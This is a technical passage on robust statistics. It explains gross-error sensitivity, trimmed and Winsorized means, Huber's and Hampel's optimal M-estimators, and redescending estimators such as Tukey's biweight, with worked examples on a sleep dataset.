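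Because of that jump, an observation that moves from just below the centre to just above it can shift the median by about 2.51/n, however short the move. Rounding can move several observations across the centre at once. If we round the sleep data to the nearest half hour, the median rises from 1.30 to 1.50, the 10% trimmed mean from 1.40 to 1.50 and the mean from 1.58 to 1.65.

An infinite λ* is a much less serious defect than an infinite γ*, which allows one blunder to cause an error of any size. If no observation moves by more than some distance h, the median can't move by more than h either. In the rounded sleep data, the largest move is 0.2 hours, and the median happens to move by exactly that much. Hampel described only "slight inconveniences" from rounding with estimators like the median.

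### Trimming and Winsorizing

The influence curve of a trimmed mean stays at its highest level in the tails, even though the estimator discards the extreme values. Trimming therefore limits the influence of an extreme value without removing it.

In the sleep data, the 10% trimmed mean leaves out 0.0 and 4.6 and equals 1.40 hours. If the patient who gained 4.6 hours had gained 1.3 instead, the largest value would be 2.4, the trimmed mean would leave that out, and the result would be 1.26. The 4.6 therefore raises the estimate by 0.14 hours, although it never enters the average, because it is trimmed in place of 2.4. Replacing 4.6 with 46 has no further effect.

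Winsorizing is an older way to set such a limit. It replaces the most extreme values with the nearest remaining ones, rather than dropping them, and then takes the mean of the whole sample. In the sleep data, 0.0 becomes 0.8 and 4.6 becomes 2.4, and the Winsorized mean is 1.44. One would expect its influence curve to rise steadily and then level off.

The actual curve has a jump. The value 2.4 now counts twice, once for itself and once for the patient with 4.6. If it had been 3.4, the ordinary mean would have risen by 0.10 and the Winsorized mean by 0.20. In a large sample with 10% Winsorizing at each end, a tenth of all observations are set to each of the two cut-off values and move with them. An extra observation just above the upper cut-off raises that value slightly, which also raises the whole tenth of observations set to it.

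For a standard normal distribution, the curve of the 10% Winsorized mean has slope 1 up to 1.28, then jumps to 1.85 and stays there. Its γ* of 1.85 is higher than the trimmed mean's 1.60, and its λ* is infinite, but it is slightly more efficient, at 97%. Hampel pointed out that trimming therefore already did what Winsorizing was supposed to do. He counted this among the first and most surprising results of the influence curve.

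Winsorizing on one side has long been common in tests of how long components last, though not under that name. Engineers often stop such a test before every component has failed and treat the survivors as if they had failed at that moment. Hampel noted that the pressure to finish early had led them to unintentionally use a slightly inefficient but "pleasantly robust" statistic.

### From γ* to bias

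The most useful property of γ* is that it turns a guess about the share of bad data into an estimate of the damage. If a fraction ε of the data comes from a distribution H, the estimate shifts by approximately ε times the average of the influence curve over H. That average is largest when all of H lies where the curve is highest, so

largest bias ≈ ε γ*.

For data with standard deviation σ, the result must be multiplied by σ. Nagy warns that the approximation needs further conditions, since some estimators have a finite γ* but a poor maximum bias, and others have an infinite γ* but a good maximum bias.

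For ε = 5%, the lower end of Hampel's range for ordinary data, we can compare the approximation with the exact worst case under Huber's contamination model. Both values are in standard deviations.

| Estimator | ε γ* | Exact largest bias |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 0.082 | 0.086 |

The approximation is slightly too low in each case. It is least accurate for the trimmed mean, for which 5% is already half the contamination it can tolerate. The mean has no row because no bound exists.

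A bias of 0.08 standard deviations matters more in larger samples, because random error shrinks as n grows and the bias does not. The standard error of the Huber estimator is 1.026/√n, which falls to 0.082, roughly the size of the bias, at about 160 observations. In a sample of 10,000 it is 0.01, and the possible bias is eight times as large. A confidence interval that allows only for random error would then be far too narrow.

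This also affects the choice of estimator. If we add the square of the exact largest bias to the variance for normal data, the median has a smaller total than the Huber estimator beyond roughly 170 observations when ε = 5%, even though the median is much less efficient. Here we are assuming that all the bad values lie far out on the same side. If they fall equally on both sides, their effects largely cancel, and the Huber estimator remains the better choice.

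### Several parameters at once

When an estimator returns several numbers, such as the intercept and slope of a line, the influence curve at each x is a vector, and its size depends on how we measure length. The unstandardised γ* uses the ordinary Euclidean norm:

γ*ᵤ = sup over x of ‖IF(x)‖.

The length of an influence vector depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose one observation has the influence vector (3, 4) and another has (4, 1). Their lengths are 5.0 and 4.1, so the first looks more influential. If we change the units of the second parameter so that its values shrink by a factor of 100, the vectors become (3, 0.04) and (4, 0.01), with lengths 3.0 and 4.0. The order reverses even though the data and the estimator are the same.

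The self-standardised version removes this dependence by measuring influence relative to the estimator's own asymptotic covariance matrix V:

γ*ₛ = sup over x of √(IF(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ IF(x)).

With a single parameter, γ*ₛ is γ* divided by the asymptotic standard deviation, which gives 1.00 for the median, 1.56 for the 10% trimmed mean and 1.60 for the Huber estimator. Dividing by √n converts it to standard errors, so in a sample of 100, one added observation can shift the Huber estimate by at most about 0.16 standard errors. With p parameters, the average of IFᵀV⁻¹IF is p, so no estimator can have a γ*ₛ below √p.

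A drawback of self-standardising is that a noisy estimator looks better, because a large V makes the same influence seem small. The information-standardised version uses the model's Fisher information matrix J instead:

γ*ᵢ = sup over x of √(IF(x)ᵀ J IF(x)).

J is the same for every estimator of a given model. The two standardised versions are equal for a fully efficient estimator, where V equals J⁻¹. Otherwise, γ*ᵢ is at least as large as γ*ₛ. For example, if we estimate the centre of two independent standard normal variables with the sample median of each, γ*ₛ is √2, or 1.41, the smallest possible value. But γ*ᵢ is 1.77, because it is scaled by J, which does not reflect the medians' extra variance.

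### Estimating γ* from a sample

All of these values assume a known distribution. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, give a version for an actual sample of n observations:

γ*(T; x₁, …, xₙ) = sup over x of |(n+1) [T(x₁, …, xₙ, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ)]|.

The gross-error sensitivity for a given sample is the maximum height of Tukey's sensitivity curve. To find it, one adds a single observation at each possible position in turn and records the largest change in the estimate.

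For the ten sleep values, the gross-error sensitivity of the mean is infinite. For the Huber estimate with its cap fixed at 0.89 hours, it is 1.40 hours, so an eleventh patient could move that estimate by at most 1.40/11 hours, or about 8 minutes. For the median it is zero, again only because the two middle values are both 1.3. The normal formula, with the rescaled MAD of 0.59 hours as the standard deviation, gives a more believable 1.253 × 0.59 = 0.74 hours for the median.

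Chakraborty and colleagues relate this quantity to worst-case stability, a concept from learning theory. An algorithm is stable in this sense if replacing one observation in any data set changes its output by at most a fixed amount. The sample version of γ* is a local counterpart, because it holds the data set fixed and varies only one observation.

The median has the smallest possible γ* at the normal distribution, but in the worst case replacing one observation can move it arbitrarily far unless the range of the data is limited. Take 101 observations, 51 of them at 0 and 50 at one million. Changing a single 0 to one million moves the median from 0 to one million. Clipping every value to a fixed interval from −τ to τ and then taking the mean limits the effect of one replacement to at most 2τ/n for any data. However, the clipped mean is biased when the true centre is far from zero, because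 the interval does not move with the data. Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether the estimators of robust statistics can provide a more principled way to build stable estimators.

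## Choosing the bound: Huber's and Hampel's optimal estimators

So far we have set the Huber estimator's cap k to 1.5 or 1.345 without justifying these numbers or the shape of its ψ-function. Huber and Hampel each found a justification, starting from different questions. In his 1964 paper, Huber looked for the estimator with the smallest variance under the most harmful contamination. In his 1968 thesis, Hampel looked for the estimator with the smallest variance at the model itself, among those whose gross-error sensitivity γ* stays below a chosen limit. For the centre of a normal distribution, both questions lead to the same capped ψ.

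### The smallest worst-case variance

Huber's data come from F = (1−ε)Φ + εH, where ε is known and H is symmetric around the same centre as the normal distribution Φ. Symmetry keeps the estimate centred on the right value, so only its variance matters. As before, the asymptotic variance of an M-estimator is

V(ψ, F) = E_F[ψ²] / (E_F[ψ′])².

For the mean, this variance equals (1−ε) + ε E_H[X²], which is unbounded because H can be arbitrarily wide. Huber wanted the ψ that minimizes the largest variance over all such H.

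We can treat this as a game in which a statistician chooses ψ and an opponent chooses F. Suppose neither player can gain by moving alone from the pair (ψ₀, F₀):

V(ψ₀, F) ≤ V(ψ₀, F₀) ≤ V(ψ, F₀) for every allowed F and ψ.

Such a pair is a saddle point, and F₀ is the least favourable distribution. ψ₀ solves Huber's problem because its variance never exceeds V(ψ₀, F₀), while any other ψ has at least that variance under F₀.

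The right-hand inequality determines ψ₀ once we know F₀. If the data have density f₀, no M-estimator beats maximum likelihood, whose ψ is −f₀′/f₀. For this to equal x in the middle and ±k outside, f₀ must be normal in the middle and exponential in the tails:

f₀(x) = (1−ε) φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,

f₀(x) = (1−ε) φ(k) e^(−k(|x|−k)) for |x| > k.

The opponent may choose this density only if it is at least (1−ε)φ(x) everywhere, since contamination adds mass to the normal part and never removes any. In the tails, the ratio of f₀ to (1−ε)φ is e^((|x|−k)²/2), which is never below 1, so the condition holds. The density must also integrate to 1. The middle contributes (1−ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)) and the two tails together contribute (1−ε) · 2φ(k)/k, which gives the equation linking k to ε:

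2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1−ε).

The left-hand inequality holds if no other F gives ψ₀ a larger V than F₀ does. The numerator of V is at most (1−ε)E_Φ[ψ₀²] + εk² because ψ₀² never exceeds k², and E_F[ψ₀′] is at least (1−ε)E_Φ[ψ₀′] because ψ₀′ is never negative. Both bounds hold with equality when all the contamination lies outside the interval from −k to k, as it does in F₀.

For ε = 0.10, the solution is k = 1.14. At this value, φ(k) = 0.2083 and Φ(−k) = 0.1271, so the left side is 0.3655 − 0.2543 = 0.111, which matches 0.1/0.9. The worst-case variance is one over the Fisher information of F₀, which is 1/[(1−ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k))] = 1/(0.9 × 0.7457) = 1.49. The same calculation for other values of ε gives the following caps.

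| ε | Optimal k | Worst-case variance | Same for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 2.05 | 2.45 |

The exponential tails surprised Huber, who had expected much heavier ones. Very distant contamination is easy to recognise, so an estimator designed for it could discard it with little loss. The most harmful contamination is hard to distinguish from good data. At ε = 0.10, about 63% of the contaminating values in F₀ lie within three standard deviations of the centre, nearly the same share as in Tukey's mixture.

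The *Short course on robust statistics* shows that the argument for the normal distribution also works for any symmetric density g whose logarithm is concave and smooth enough. The least favourable density is proportional to g where |g′/g| is at most k and has exponential tails beyond that region.

### The smallest variance under a limit on γ*

Hampel's problem concerns a model with a single parameter θ and score s(x), the derivative of the log density with respect to θ, and involves no contaminating distribution. A Fisher-consistent M-estimator has the influence curve ψ(x)/E[ψs], and its asymptotic variance is the mean of the squared curve. Maximum likelihood, with ψ = s, has the smallest variance, but its γ* may be infinite. For any achievable limit on γ*, Hampel's theorem gives the estimator with the smallest variance.

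For any b > 0, there is a constant a such that the function

ψ̃(x) = s(x) − a, cut off at −b and b,

has mean zero under the model. Write d for E[ψ̃s], which is positive. Among all ψ with mean zero, E[ψs] ≠ 0 and γ* at most b/d, this ψ̃ has the smallest asymptotic variance, and the only other solutions are multiples of it.

The constant a makes the estimator Fisher consistent. A score has mean zero, but clipping its largest values lowers the mean, and clipping its smallest values raises it. If the two effects don't cancel, the estimator will be wrong even with perfect data. Subtracting a before clipping keeps the mean at zero.

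We can prove the theorem by completing a square. Rescale every candidate so that E[ψs] = 1, which makes ψ its own influence curve. Then compare ψ with the function (s − a)/d:

E[((s − a)/d − ψ)²] = E[(s − a)²]/d² − 2/d + E[ψ²].

The middle term has this simple form because ψ has mean zero and E[ψs] = 1. Only the last term depends on ψ, so the ψ with the smallest variance is the one closest to (s − a)/d. If |ψ(x)| may not exceed b/d, the closest choice is ψ̃/d, which at each x equals (s(x) − a)/d where that is within the limit and ±b/d elsewhere.

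For the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the score is x. The two cuts are symmetric, so a = 0, and ψ̃ is Huber's ψ with k = b. Hampel's theorem therefore gives Huber's estimator without using a contaminating distribution. Each value of k is optimal when the limit on the gross-error sensitivity is γ* = k/(1 − 2Φ(−k)).

The theorem is about influence curves, so it isn't limited to M-estimators. Rousseeuw, in *Estimation and Testing by Means of Optimally Robust Statistics*, applied it to estimators built from ordered observations and found that the optimal one is the trimmed mean, with a share Φ(−k) trimmed at each end (12.7% for k = 1.14). At the normal distribution, this trimmed mean has the same influence curve as the Huber estimator, and so the same efficiency and γ*. The two estimators can differ when the data depart from the model.

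### Estimating spread: an asymmetric cut

If the unknown parameter is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the score at σ = 1 is x² − 1. The score is not symmetric, since it never falls below −1 and has no upper limit. Hampel's solution is

ψ̃(x) = x² − 1 − a, cut off at −b and b.

Suppose we want the influence to stop growing at two standard deviations. The equation for a then gives a = −0.08 and b = 3.08. The lower cut has no effect, because x² − 1 − a is never less than −0.92. The influence is −0.62 for an observation at the centre and +2.09 for one beyond two standard deviations. This estimator is 89% efficient, while the standard deviation is fully efficient but has an infinite γ*.

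The lower cut takes effect only when the limit on γ* falls below about 1.24. As b shrinks to zero, the estimator approaches the rescaled MAD, whose influence takes only the values −1.166 and +1.166. Rousseeuw gives the formula for this smallest γ*, which works out to 1.166, but prints the result as 1.417. The rescaled MAD has an efficiency of only 37%, so minimizing γ* sacrifices much more efficiency for spread than for location.

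### What a lower limit costs

The table compares caps for estimating location at the standard normal distribution with known scale. The last column gives the largest variance under 10% symmetric contamination, the quantity Huber minimised.

| k | γ* | Efficiency | Worst-case variance, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (mean) | infinite | 100% | infinite |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 96.4% | 1.52 |
| 1.345 | 1.64 | 95.0% | 1.50 |
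| 1.14 | 1.53 | 92.5% | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 79.2% | 1.61 |
| 0 (median) | 1.25 | 63.7% | 1.94 |

The first reductions in γ* reduce efficiency only slightly. Going from the mean to k = 1.5 lowers γ* from infinity to 1.73 and reduces efficiency by less than 4%. Going from k = 0.5 to the median lowers γ* by only 0.05 and reduces efficiency by more than 15 percentage points. The last column hardly changes between k = 1.14 and k = 1.5, so the exact value of k matters little for Huber's criterion. Someone who expects about 10% contamination but uses k = 1.345 loses less than 1% in the worst case.

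No cap can bring γ* below the median's 1.253, the minimum for any Fisher-consistent estimator of a normal centre. The identity behind that minimum, E[X · IF] = 1, becomes E[IF · s] = 1 for a general score s. Since E[IF] = 0, it follows that for any constant a

1 = E[IF · (s − a)] ≤ γ* E|s − a|.

This gives 1.253 for location, with s = x and a = 0, and 1.166 for spread, with s = x² − 1 and a equal to the median of s. For location, Loh states that γ* is at least 1/(2f(0)) for any symmetric density f with a concave logarithm, and that the median is the only M-estimator that attains this bound. An estimator that is not Fisher consistent can have a lower γ*. Half the sample median, for example, has a γ* of 0.63, but it estimates half the centre.

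### From a share of bad data to a cap

Hampel's theorem does not determine which limit on γ* to choose. Huber's equation gives a k for each ε, but it is based only on variance, and bias matters more as the sample grows.

Kohl, in *Asymptotic Theory of Robustness*, summarises Helmut Rieder's way of combining the two. Rieder lets the share of contamination fall with the sample size as r/√n, so that the bias stays comparable to the random error, and minimises the largest mean squared error. In units of 1/n this is

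E[IF²] + r²γ*².

For each r, the solution is one of Hampel's optimal estimators. For the normal centre, the condition that fixes the cap reduces to

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = r².

The left side is the same as in Huber's equation, and r² takes the place of ε/(1−ε). For a sample of n observations with a share ε of bad values, r² is nε². With 5% contamination, k is 1.42 for 20 observations, 0.86 for 100 and 0.23 for 1,000, whereas Huber's equation gives 1.40 for any sample size. So the usual k of 1.345 or 1.5 suits small samples or rare errors, but it gives too much weight to efficiency in large samples with one-sided contamination.

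### Fitting the estimator by hand

For the sleep data, with k = 1.5 and hence a cap of 0.890 hours, a single step from the median of 1.3 gives the Huber estimate. The ten residuals are −1.3, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.1 and 3.3. Three of them exceed the cap, so replace them with −0.890, 0.890 and 0.890. The sum of all ten is then 0.590. Seven residuals are uncapped, and the sum falls by 7 for every hour that the estimate rises, so the next estimate is

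1.3 + 0.590/7 = 1.384.

The same three residuals exceed the cap at 1.384, so the sum is exactly zero and the calculation is finished. With other data, the calculation may take several rounds.

The result is also a weighted mean in which uncapped observations have weight 1 and each of the others is weighted by the cap divided by the size of its residual. The patients whose differences in sleep were 0, 2.4 and 4.6 hours have weights of 0.64, 0.88 and 0.28, respectively. Lowering k moves the estimate towards the median, from 1.371 at k = 1.345 to 1.354 at k = 1.14 and 1.300 at k = 0.5.

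### Estimating the scale as well

The theory above measures residuals in units of a known standard deviation. In practice the standard deviation is unknown, and using a fixed cap instead makes the estimate depend on the units of the data. With the sleep data in hours, a cap of 1.5 gives an estimate of 1.41 hours. In minutes, the same cap limits almost every residual and gives the median, 1.30 hours. In days, it limits none of them and gives the mean, 1.58 hours.

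A poor guess at the scale has the same effect as a poor choice of k. If the assumed scale is a third of the true one, k = 1.5 acts like k = 0.5, and the efficiency at the normal model drops from 96% to 79%. If it is three times the true one, k = 1.5 acts like k = 4.5, and γ* rises to about 4.5.

The scale estimate must also be robust. Suppose we use the standard deviation and a clerk writes 46 for 4.6. The standard deviation rises from 1.23 to 14.2 hours, the cap rises to 21 hours, and the Huber estimate becomes 3.61 hours. With the MAD, the Huber estimate stays at 1.38 hours. Hampel noted that any robust scale estimate can be combined with Huber's ψ to make the result independent of the units. The simplest way is to compute the MAD first and then hold it fixed, as in the example.

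Huber also proposed estimating centre and scale together. The obvious method is maximum likelihood, which minimises the sum of ρ((xᵢ − T)/S) + log S, but this is generally not a convex problem even when ρ is convex, so a computer may stop at a local minimum. Huber instead minimised

Σ [ρ((xᵢ − T)/S) + a] S

over T and S, with a constant a that makes the scale Fisher consistent. This is jointly convex whenever ρ is convex. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations. The first is the usual Σψ = 0 for the centre. For Huber's ρ, the second becomes

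average of ψ((xᵢ − T)/S)² = E_Φ[ψ²].

ψ² equals x² up to the cap and is constant beyond it, so this is a parabola cut off from above, the same form as in Hampel's optimal scale estimator.

For the sleep data with k = 1.5, the right side is 0.778, and the solution is T = 1.40 hours and S = 0.73 hours. Recording 4.6 as 46 changes neither value. The *Short course on robust statistics* points out two limitations of the method. Choosing the right value of a requires knowing the error distribution exactly, and some desirable properties, such as ignoring very distant observations altogether, require a ρ that is not convex.

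### If the contamination is one-sided

Huber's minimax variance result allows only symmetric contamination, but real errors need not be symmetric. For example, a patient who misreads a questionnaire may always overstate sleep. Under one-sided contamination, the estimate converges to the wrong value, and a bound on the variance does not limit this bias.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, used a simulation to measure how much outliers damage the usual 95% interval around the Huber estimate with k = 1.345. They drew 10,000 normal samples for each setting and placed a share of the observations 4 standard deviations above the centre. The table shows how often the interval contained the true centre.

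| Sample size | 5% bad | 10% bad | 20% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 92% | 84% | 45% |
| 100 | 88% | 67% | 8% |
| 200 | 82% | 39% | 0% |

The intervals fail because they narrow around a biased value as the sample grows. With 10% of the data at 4, the bias is about 0.18 standard deviations at any sample size. At n = 200, the average interval extends only 0.175 on each side.

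Fraiman and colleagues solved the problem without assuming symmetry. They allowed any H and looked for the ψ that gives the shortest interval with the promised coverage in the worst case. The exact solution is more complicated than Huber's ψ, but in every case they considered, Huber's ψ with the same cap as the exact solution gave interval lengths that agreed to four decimal places. The cap has to be smaller than when symmetry is assumed. For a 95% interval with 10% contamination, it is 0.79 for 20 observations, 0.53 for 100 and 0.34 for 500. With 5% contamination and 100 observations it is 0.84, close to the 0.86 from Rieder's criterion.

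So the objection doesn't change the shape of Huber's ψ, but it does make the usual interval too narrow. At n = 100 with 10% contamination, the guaranteed interval extends 0.36 standard deviations on each side, compared with about 0.25 for the usual one. At n = 500 it still extends 0.24. It can't shrink to zero as n grows, because 10% contamination can shift even the median by 0.14.

### If the model is different

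Both theorems describe the best estimator near one chosen model, usually the normal distribution. Hampel's limit is even more local, because γ* describes only the effect of vanishingly small contamination. Fraiman and colleagues credit Martin and Zamar with removing this restriction in 1993 by limiting the largest bias itself instead of γ*.

The optimal ψ also changes only modestly if one measures closeness to the normal distribution differently. Huber considered all symmetric distributions whose cumulative distribution function differs from Φ by at most ε at any point, including cases in which good observations have moved away from the middle. The optimal ψ is then slightly flatter near zero, equals x further out, and is constant in the tails. Huber's solution holds only for ε up to about 0.03, and *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) extended it to larger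 values.

Away from its worst case, the estimator with k = 1.14 has a variance of 1.08 for exactly normal data and 1.31 in Tukey's mixture with ε = 0.10, where the mean and the median both have a variance of 1.80. Its variance is at most 1.49 under any symmetric contamination of that size. This protection across many distributions is more useful than being exactly optimal at one of them. Hampel expected that people who had insisted on "optimal" procedures would now insist on "optimal robust" ones, and regarded this as a possible disadvantage of having a theory.

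An estimator with a good worst-case variance can still be inefficient in easier cases. If all the contamination lies ten standard deviations from the centre, half on each side, the Huber estimator with k = 1.14 still has a variance of 1.49, because each distant value has the maximum influence the bound allows. An estimator that ignored those values and averaged the rest would have a variance of 1.11.

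## Rejecting distant observations gradually

A Huber estimator limits the influence of a distant observation but never reduces it to zero. In the sleep data with 4.6 miswritten as 46, the Huber estimate is 1.38 hours, compared with 1.26 without that impossible value.

Dropping such values before averaging removes their pull on the mean, but the estimate then jumps when a value crosses the cut-off. For example, one rule drops any value more than three rescaled MADs (1.78 hours) from the median and averages the rest. If the largest gain in the sleep data had been 3.0 hours, the rule would keep it, and the mean would be 1.42 hours. If that gain had been six minutes longer, at 3.1 hours, the rule would drop it, and the mean would be 1.24 hours, more than ten minutes lower.

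Hampel objected that hard rules treat an observation as completely good up to some distance and completely bad just beyond it. He proposed a ψ-function that falls smoothly to zero, leaving a "region of doubt" between good and bad observations. Estimators with such a ψ-function are called redescending. His estimator 25A gives 1.40 hours whether the largest gain is 3.0 or 3.1. As that gain rises from 3.2 to about 5.1 hours, the estimate falls from 1.40 to 1.26 and then stays there. Hampel added that the computer program should list the rejected values separately so that someone can look at them.

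### Two shapes for ψ

Hampel's three-part ψ has bends at a, b and c. For positive x it is

ψ(x) = x for x ≤ a,

ψ(x) = a for a < x ≤ b,

ψ(x) = a (c − x)/(c − b) for b < x ≤ c,

ψ(x) = 0 for x > c,

and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). It matches Huber's ψ with cap a as far as b, then descends in a straight line to the rejection point c. In 25A, the bends are at 2.5, 4.5 and 9.5 MADs, or about 1.7, 3.0 and 6.4 standard deviations for normal data.

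Tukey's biweight, also called the bisquare, has no corners:

ψ(x) = x (1 − (x/c)²)² for |x| ≤ c, and 0 beyond.

Tukey's biweight has the loss ρ(x) = (c²/6)[1 − (1 − (x/c)²)³] for |x| ≤ c and c²/6 beyond that, so c is its rejection point. The usual choice, c = 4.685 standard deviations, makes the estimator 95% efficient for normal data. With this choice, ψ rises to a peak of 1.34 at c/√5, or 2.1 standard deviations, and immediately starts falling. An observation three standard deviations out has about a third of the weight of a central one.

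Both shapes remain in common use. The R function lmrob fits robust regressions, and according to R-Forge's *psi functions*, every ψ it offers is redescending. The choices include the biweight and Hampel's function.

### What a steep descent costs

Huber thought the biweight was not quite as good as Hampel's earlier designs because it is "redescending too steeply in the flanks". He also considered it more arbitrary, and guessed that it became popular because it looks smoother and simpler.

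A steep fall in ψ can increase the variance of an M-estimator, V = E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])², because ψ′ is negative where ψ falls, so observations there reduce the denominator. If the estimate drifts towards such an observation, its influence grows and reinforces the drift. The biweight's slope, ψ′(x) = (1 − u²)(1 − 5u²) with u = x/c, falls to −0.8 at 3.6 standard deviations, while the slope of 25A never goes below −0.5.

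The table compares four estimators with known scale. The last two columns give the variance when 10% of the data are contaminated symmetrically, first at the most harmful distance and then at ten standard deviations. The second row is a three-part ψ with bends at 1.35, 3.15 and 7.2 standard deviations, chosen to match the biweight's efficiency.

| Estimator | Efficiency | γ* | Steepest fall | Variance, worst distance | Variance, 10 s.d. |
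|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 95% | 1.64 | none | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Three-part, 95% | 95% | 1.64 | −0.33 | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 95% | 1.77 | −0.80 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| 25A | 98% | 1.86 | −0.50 | 1.78 | 1.14 |

When the contamination is distant, the redescending estimators have a variance close to 1.11, which is what we would get by removing the bad values and averaging the rest. They do worse than the Huber estimator when the contamination lies on the descending part of their influence curves. The biweight is harmed most by contamination at about 2.9 standard deviations, where the negative slope alone raises its variance by 19%. For the matched three-part function, the negative slope adds 10%.

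Huber's criticism holds at equal efficiency, but the difference is only about 3% in the worst case. He said the flaw might be negligible to users, though large enough to annoy people who design estimators. The size of the cap matters as well as the steepness of the descent. 25A falls more gently than the biweight but has a higher worst-case variance because its cap is larger. Hampel, Rousseeuw and Ronchetti (1981) proved in *The Change-of-Variance Curve and Optimal Redescending M-Estimators* that the hyperbolic tangent descent is the best by the change-of-variance criterion.

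### Computing the estimate by reweighting

Like the Huber estimate, a redescending estimate is a weighted mean of the observations. An observation with residual r = x − T has weight ψ(r)/r, or 1 when r = 0. The weights depend on T, so we have to iterate:

1. Start with T equal to the median.
2. Compute the MAD and keep it fixed. It sets the bends or the constant c.
3. Compute the residuals and their weights ψ(r)/r.
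4. Replace T by the weighted mean, and repeat from step 3 until T stops changing.

For the sleep data, the median is 1.3 hours and the MAD is 0.4, so 25A bends at 1.0, 1.8 and 3.8 hours from the median. The first step gives these weights.

| Observation | Residual | ψ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −1.3 | −1.00 | 0.769 |
| Seven middle values | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.30 in total | 1 each |
| 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.909 |
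| 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.25 | 0.076 |

The value 4.6 lies on the descent, where ψ = 1.0 × (3.8 − 3.3)/(3.8 − 1.8) = 0.25, and its weight is 0.25/3.3 = 0.076. The ψ values sum to −0.05 and the weights to 8.754, so the new estimate is

1.3 − 0.05/8.754 = 1.294.

Further steps bring it to 1.292, which agrees with Hampel's published 1.29. The biweight has its rejection point at 2.78 hours for these data, so it assigns zero weight to the 4.6 and gives 1.25.

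Reweighting never increases the total loss. For Huber's, Hampel's and Tukey's functions, the weight ψ(r)/r never grows with distance, which makes ρ a concave function of r². A concave function lies below its tangent, so for a current residual r₀ with weight w₀,

ρ(r) ≤ ρ(r₀) + ½w₀(r² − r₀²).

Summing over the observations gives an upper bound on the total loss that equals the loss at the current T. The weighted mean minimises this bound, so the loss at the new T is no higher than at the old one. However, repeating this update is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

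### Several solutions

A redescending loss is flat far from zero, so it can't be convex, and the estimating equation can have several solutions. Some are meaningless, because the equation holds trivially when T is farther than c from every observation and all the ψ values are zero. In the sleep data with 46 written for 4.6, for example, the mean is 5.72 hours, and every observation lies more than 2.78 hours from it. A biweight calculation started at the mean would give all ten observations zero weight and fail at the first step, where it would have to divide by zero.

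Other false solutions look perfectly reasonable. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, and one of them is faulty. The ten readings are

1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 29, 30, 30, 31.

The median is 4.5 and the MAD is 3, so the biweight's constant is c = 4.685 × 3/0.6745 = 20.8. At T = 3, the four high readings are at least 26 away and get no weight, while the six low readings balance exactly. At T = 30, the low readings are at least 25 away and get no weight, while the four high readings balance. Both values of T are local minima of the loss. Reweighting ends at 3 if it starts from the median or any other point within the range of the data below about 17.9. If it starts above 17.9 within that range, such as from an old estimate made with the faulty instrument, it ends at 30.

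The Huber estimator with k = 1.5 gives 7.4 from any starting value, although no instrument gave a reading near that.

More data need not solve the problem. Freedman and Diaconis (1982), in *On Inconsistent M-Estimators*, gave examples in which an M-estimator with a non-convex loss fails to converge to the right value because the density has several peaks. For example, if half the errors lie close to −3 and half close to +3, and the biweight's c is 4.685, then ψ′ at the true centre is about −0.62 for every observation, so the centre is a local maximum of the expected loss. *Dimension Independent Generalization Error by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) states the general condition for regression with the biweight, which is that the true coefficients are a local minimum only if E[ψ′], which also appears in the variance formula, is positive.

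If the errors have a symmetric density with a single peak, the expected loss is lowest at the true centre. *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Redescending M-estimators in Linear Models with Increasing Dimension* (2016) uses a result of this kind to study regressions whose number of coefficients grows with the sample size. In *On consistent M-estimators* (1994), Mizera examined when a solution exists and is unique if the residuals are divided by an estimated scale, and proved a conjecture of Freedman and Diaconis for symmetric distributions.

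### Remedies and their guarantees

The usual remedy is a good starting value. *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (2026) recommends starting from a robust estimate such as the median, or making the loss wide enough to cover all plausible values of the parameter. It also notes that a loss that flattens sooner lowers the gross-error sensitivity but narrows the range over which the equation can locate the parameter.

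We can also start from many points and compare the total loss at each solution. In the two-instrument example, the loss is about 294 at T = 3 and 435 at T = 30, so 3 is the global minimum. Choosing the lowest loss here amounts to a majority vote, and would give the wrong answer if the faulty instrument had supplied the six low readings. For a single location parameter, we can evaluate the loss on a fine grid, but the search is much harder with many parameters. *Almost Sure Uniqueness of a Global Minimum Without Convexity* (2018) mentions repeated starts and branch-and-bound, which divides the parameter space and discards regions that can't contain the minimum. The paper's own result is about when exact ties for the lowest loss have probability zero, and doesn't make the minimum easier to find.

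Deterministic annealing begins with a loss so wide that it has one minimum, then narrows it in small steps while following that minimum. For the ten readings, the estimate starts near the mean of 13.8 and moves down to 3. *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (2010) presents an estimator of this kind that becomes a mean with hard rejection at the end of the annealing. The paper criticises an earlier annealing method because that method's asymptotic variance becomes infinite in the last stages.

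For regression, *Convergence guarantees for a class of non-convex and non-smooth optimization problems* (2018) shows that a gradient method on the biweight loss, started at a random point, almost surely converges to a point with zero gradient and no downward curvature. This guarantee is weak because both 3 and 30 meet these conditions in the example above.

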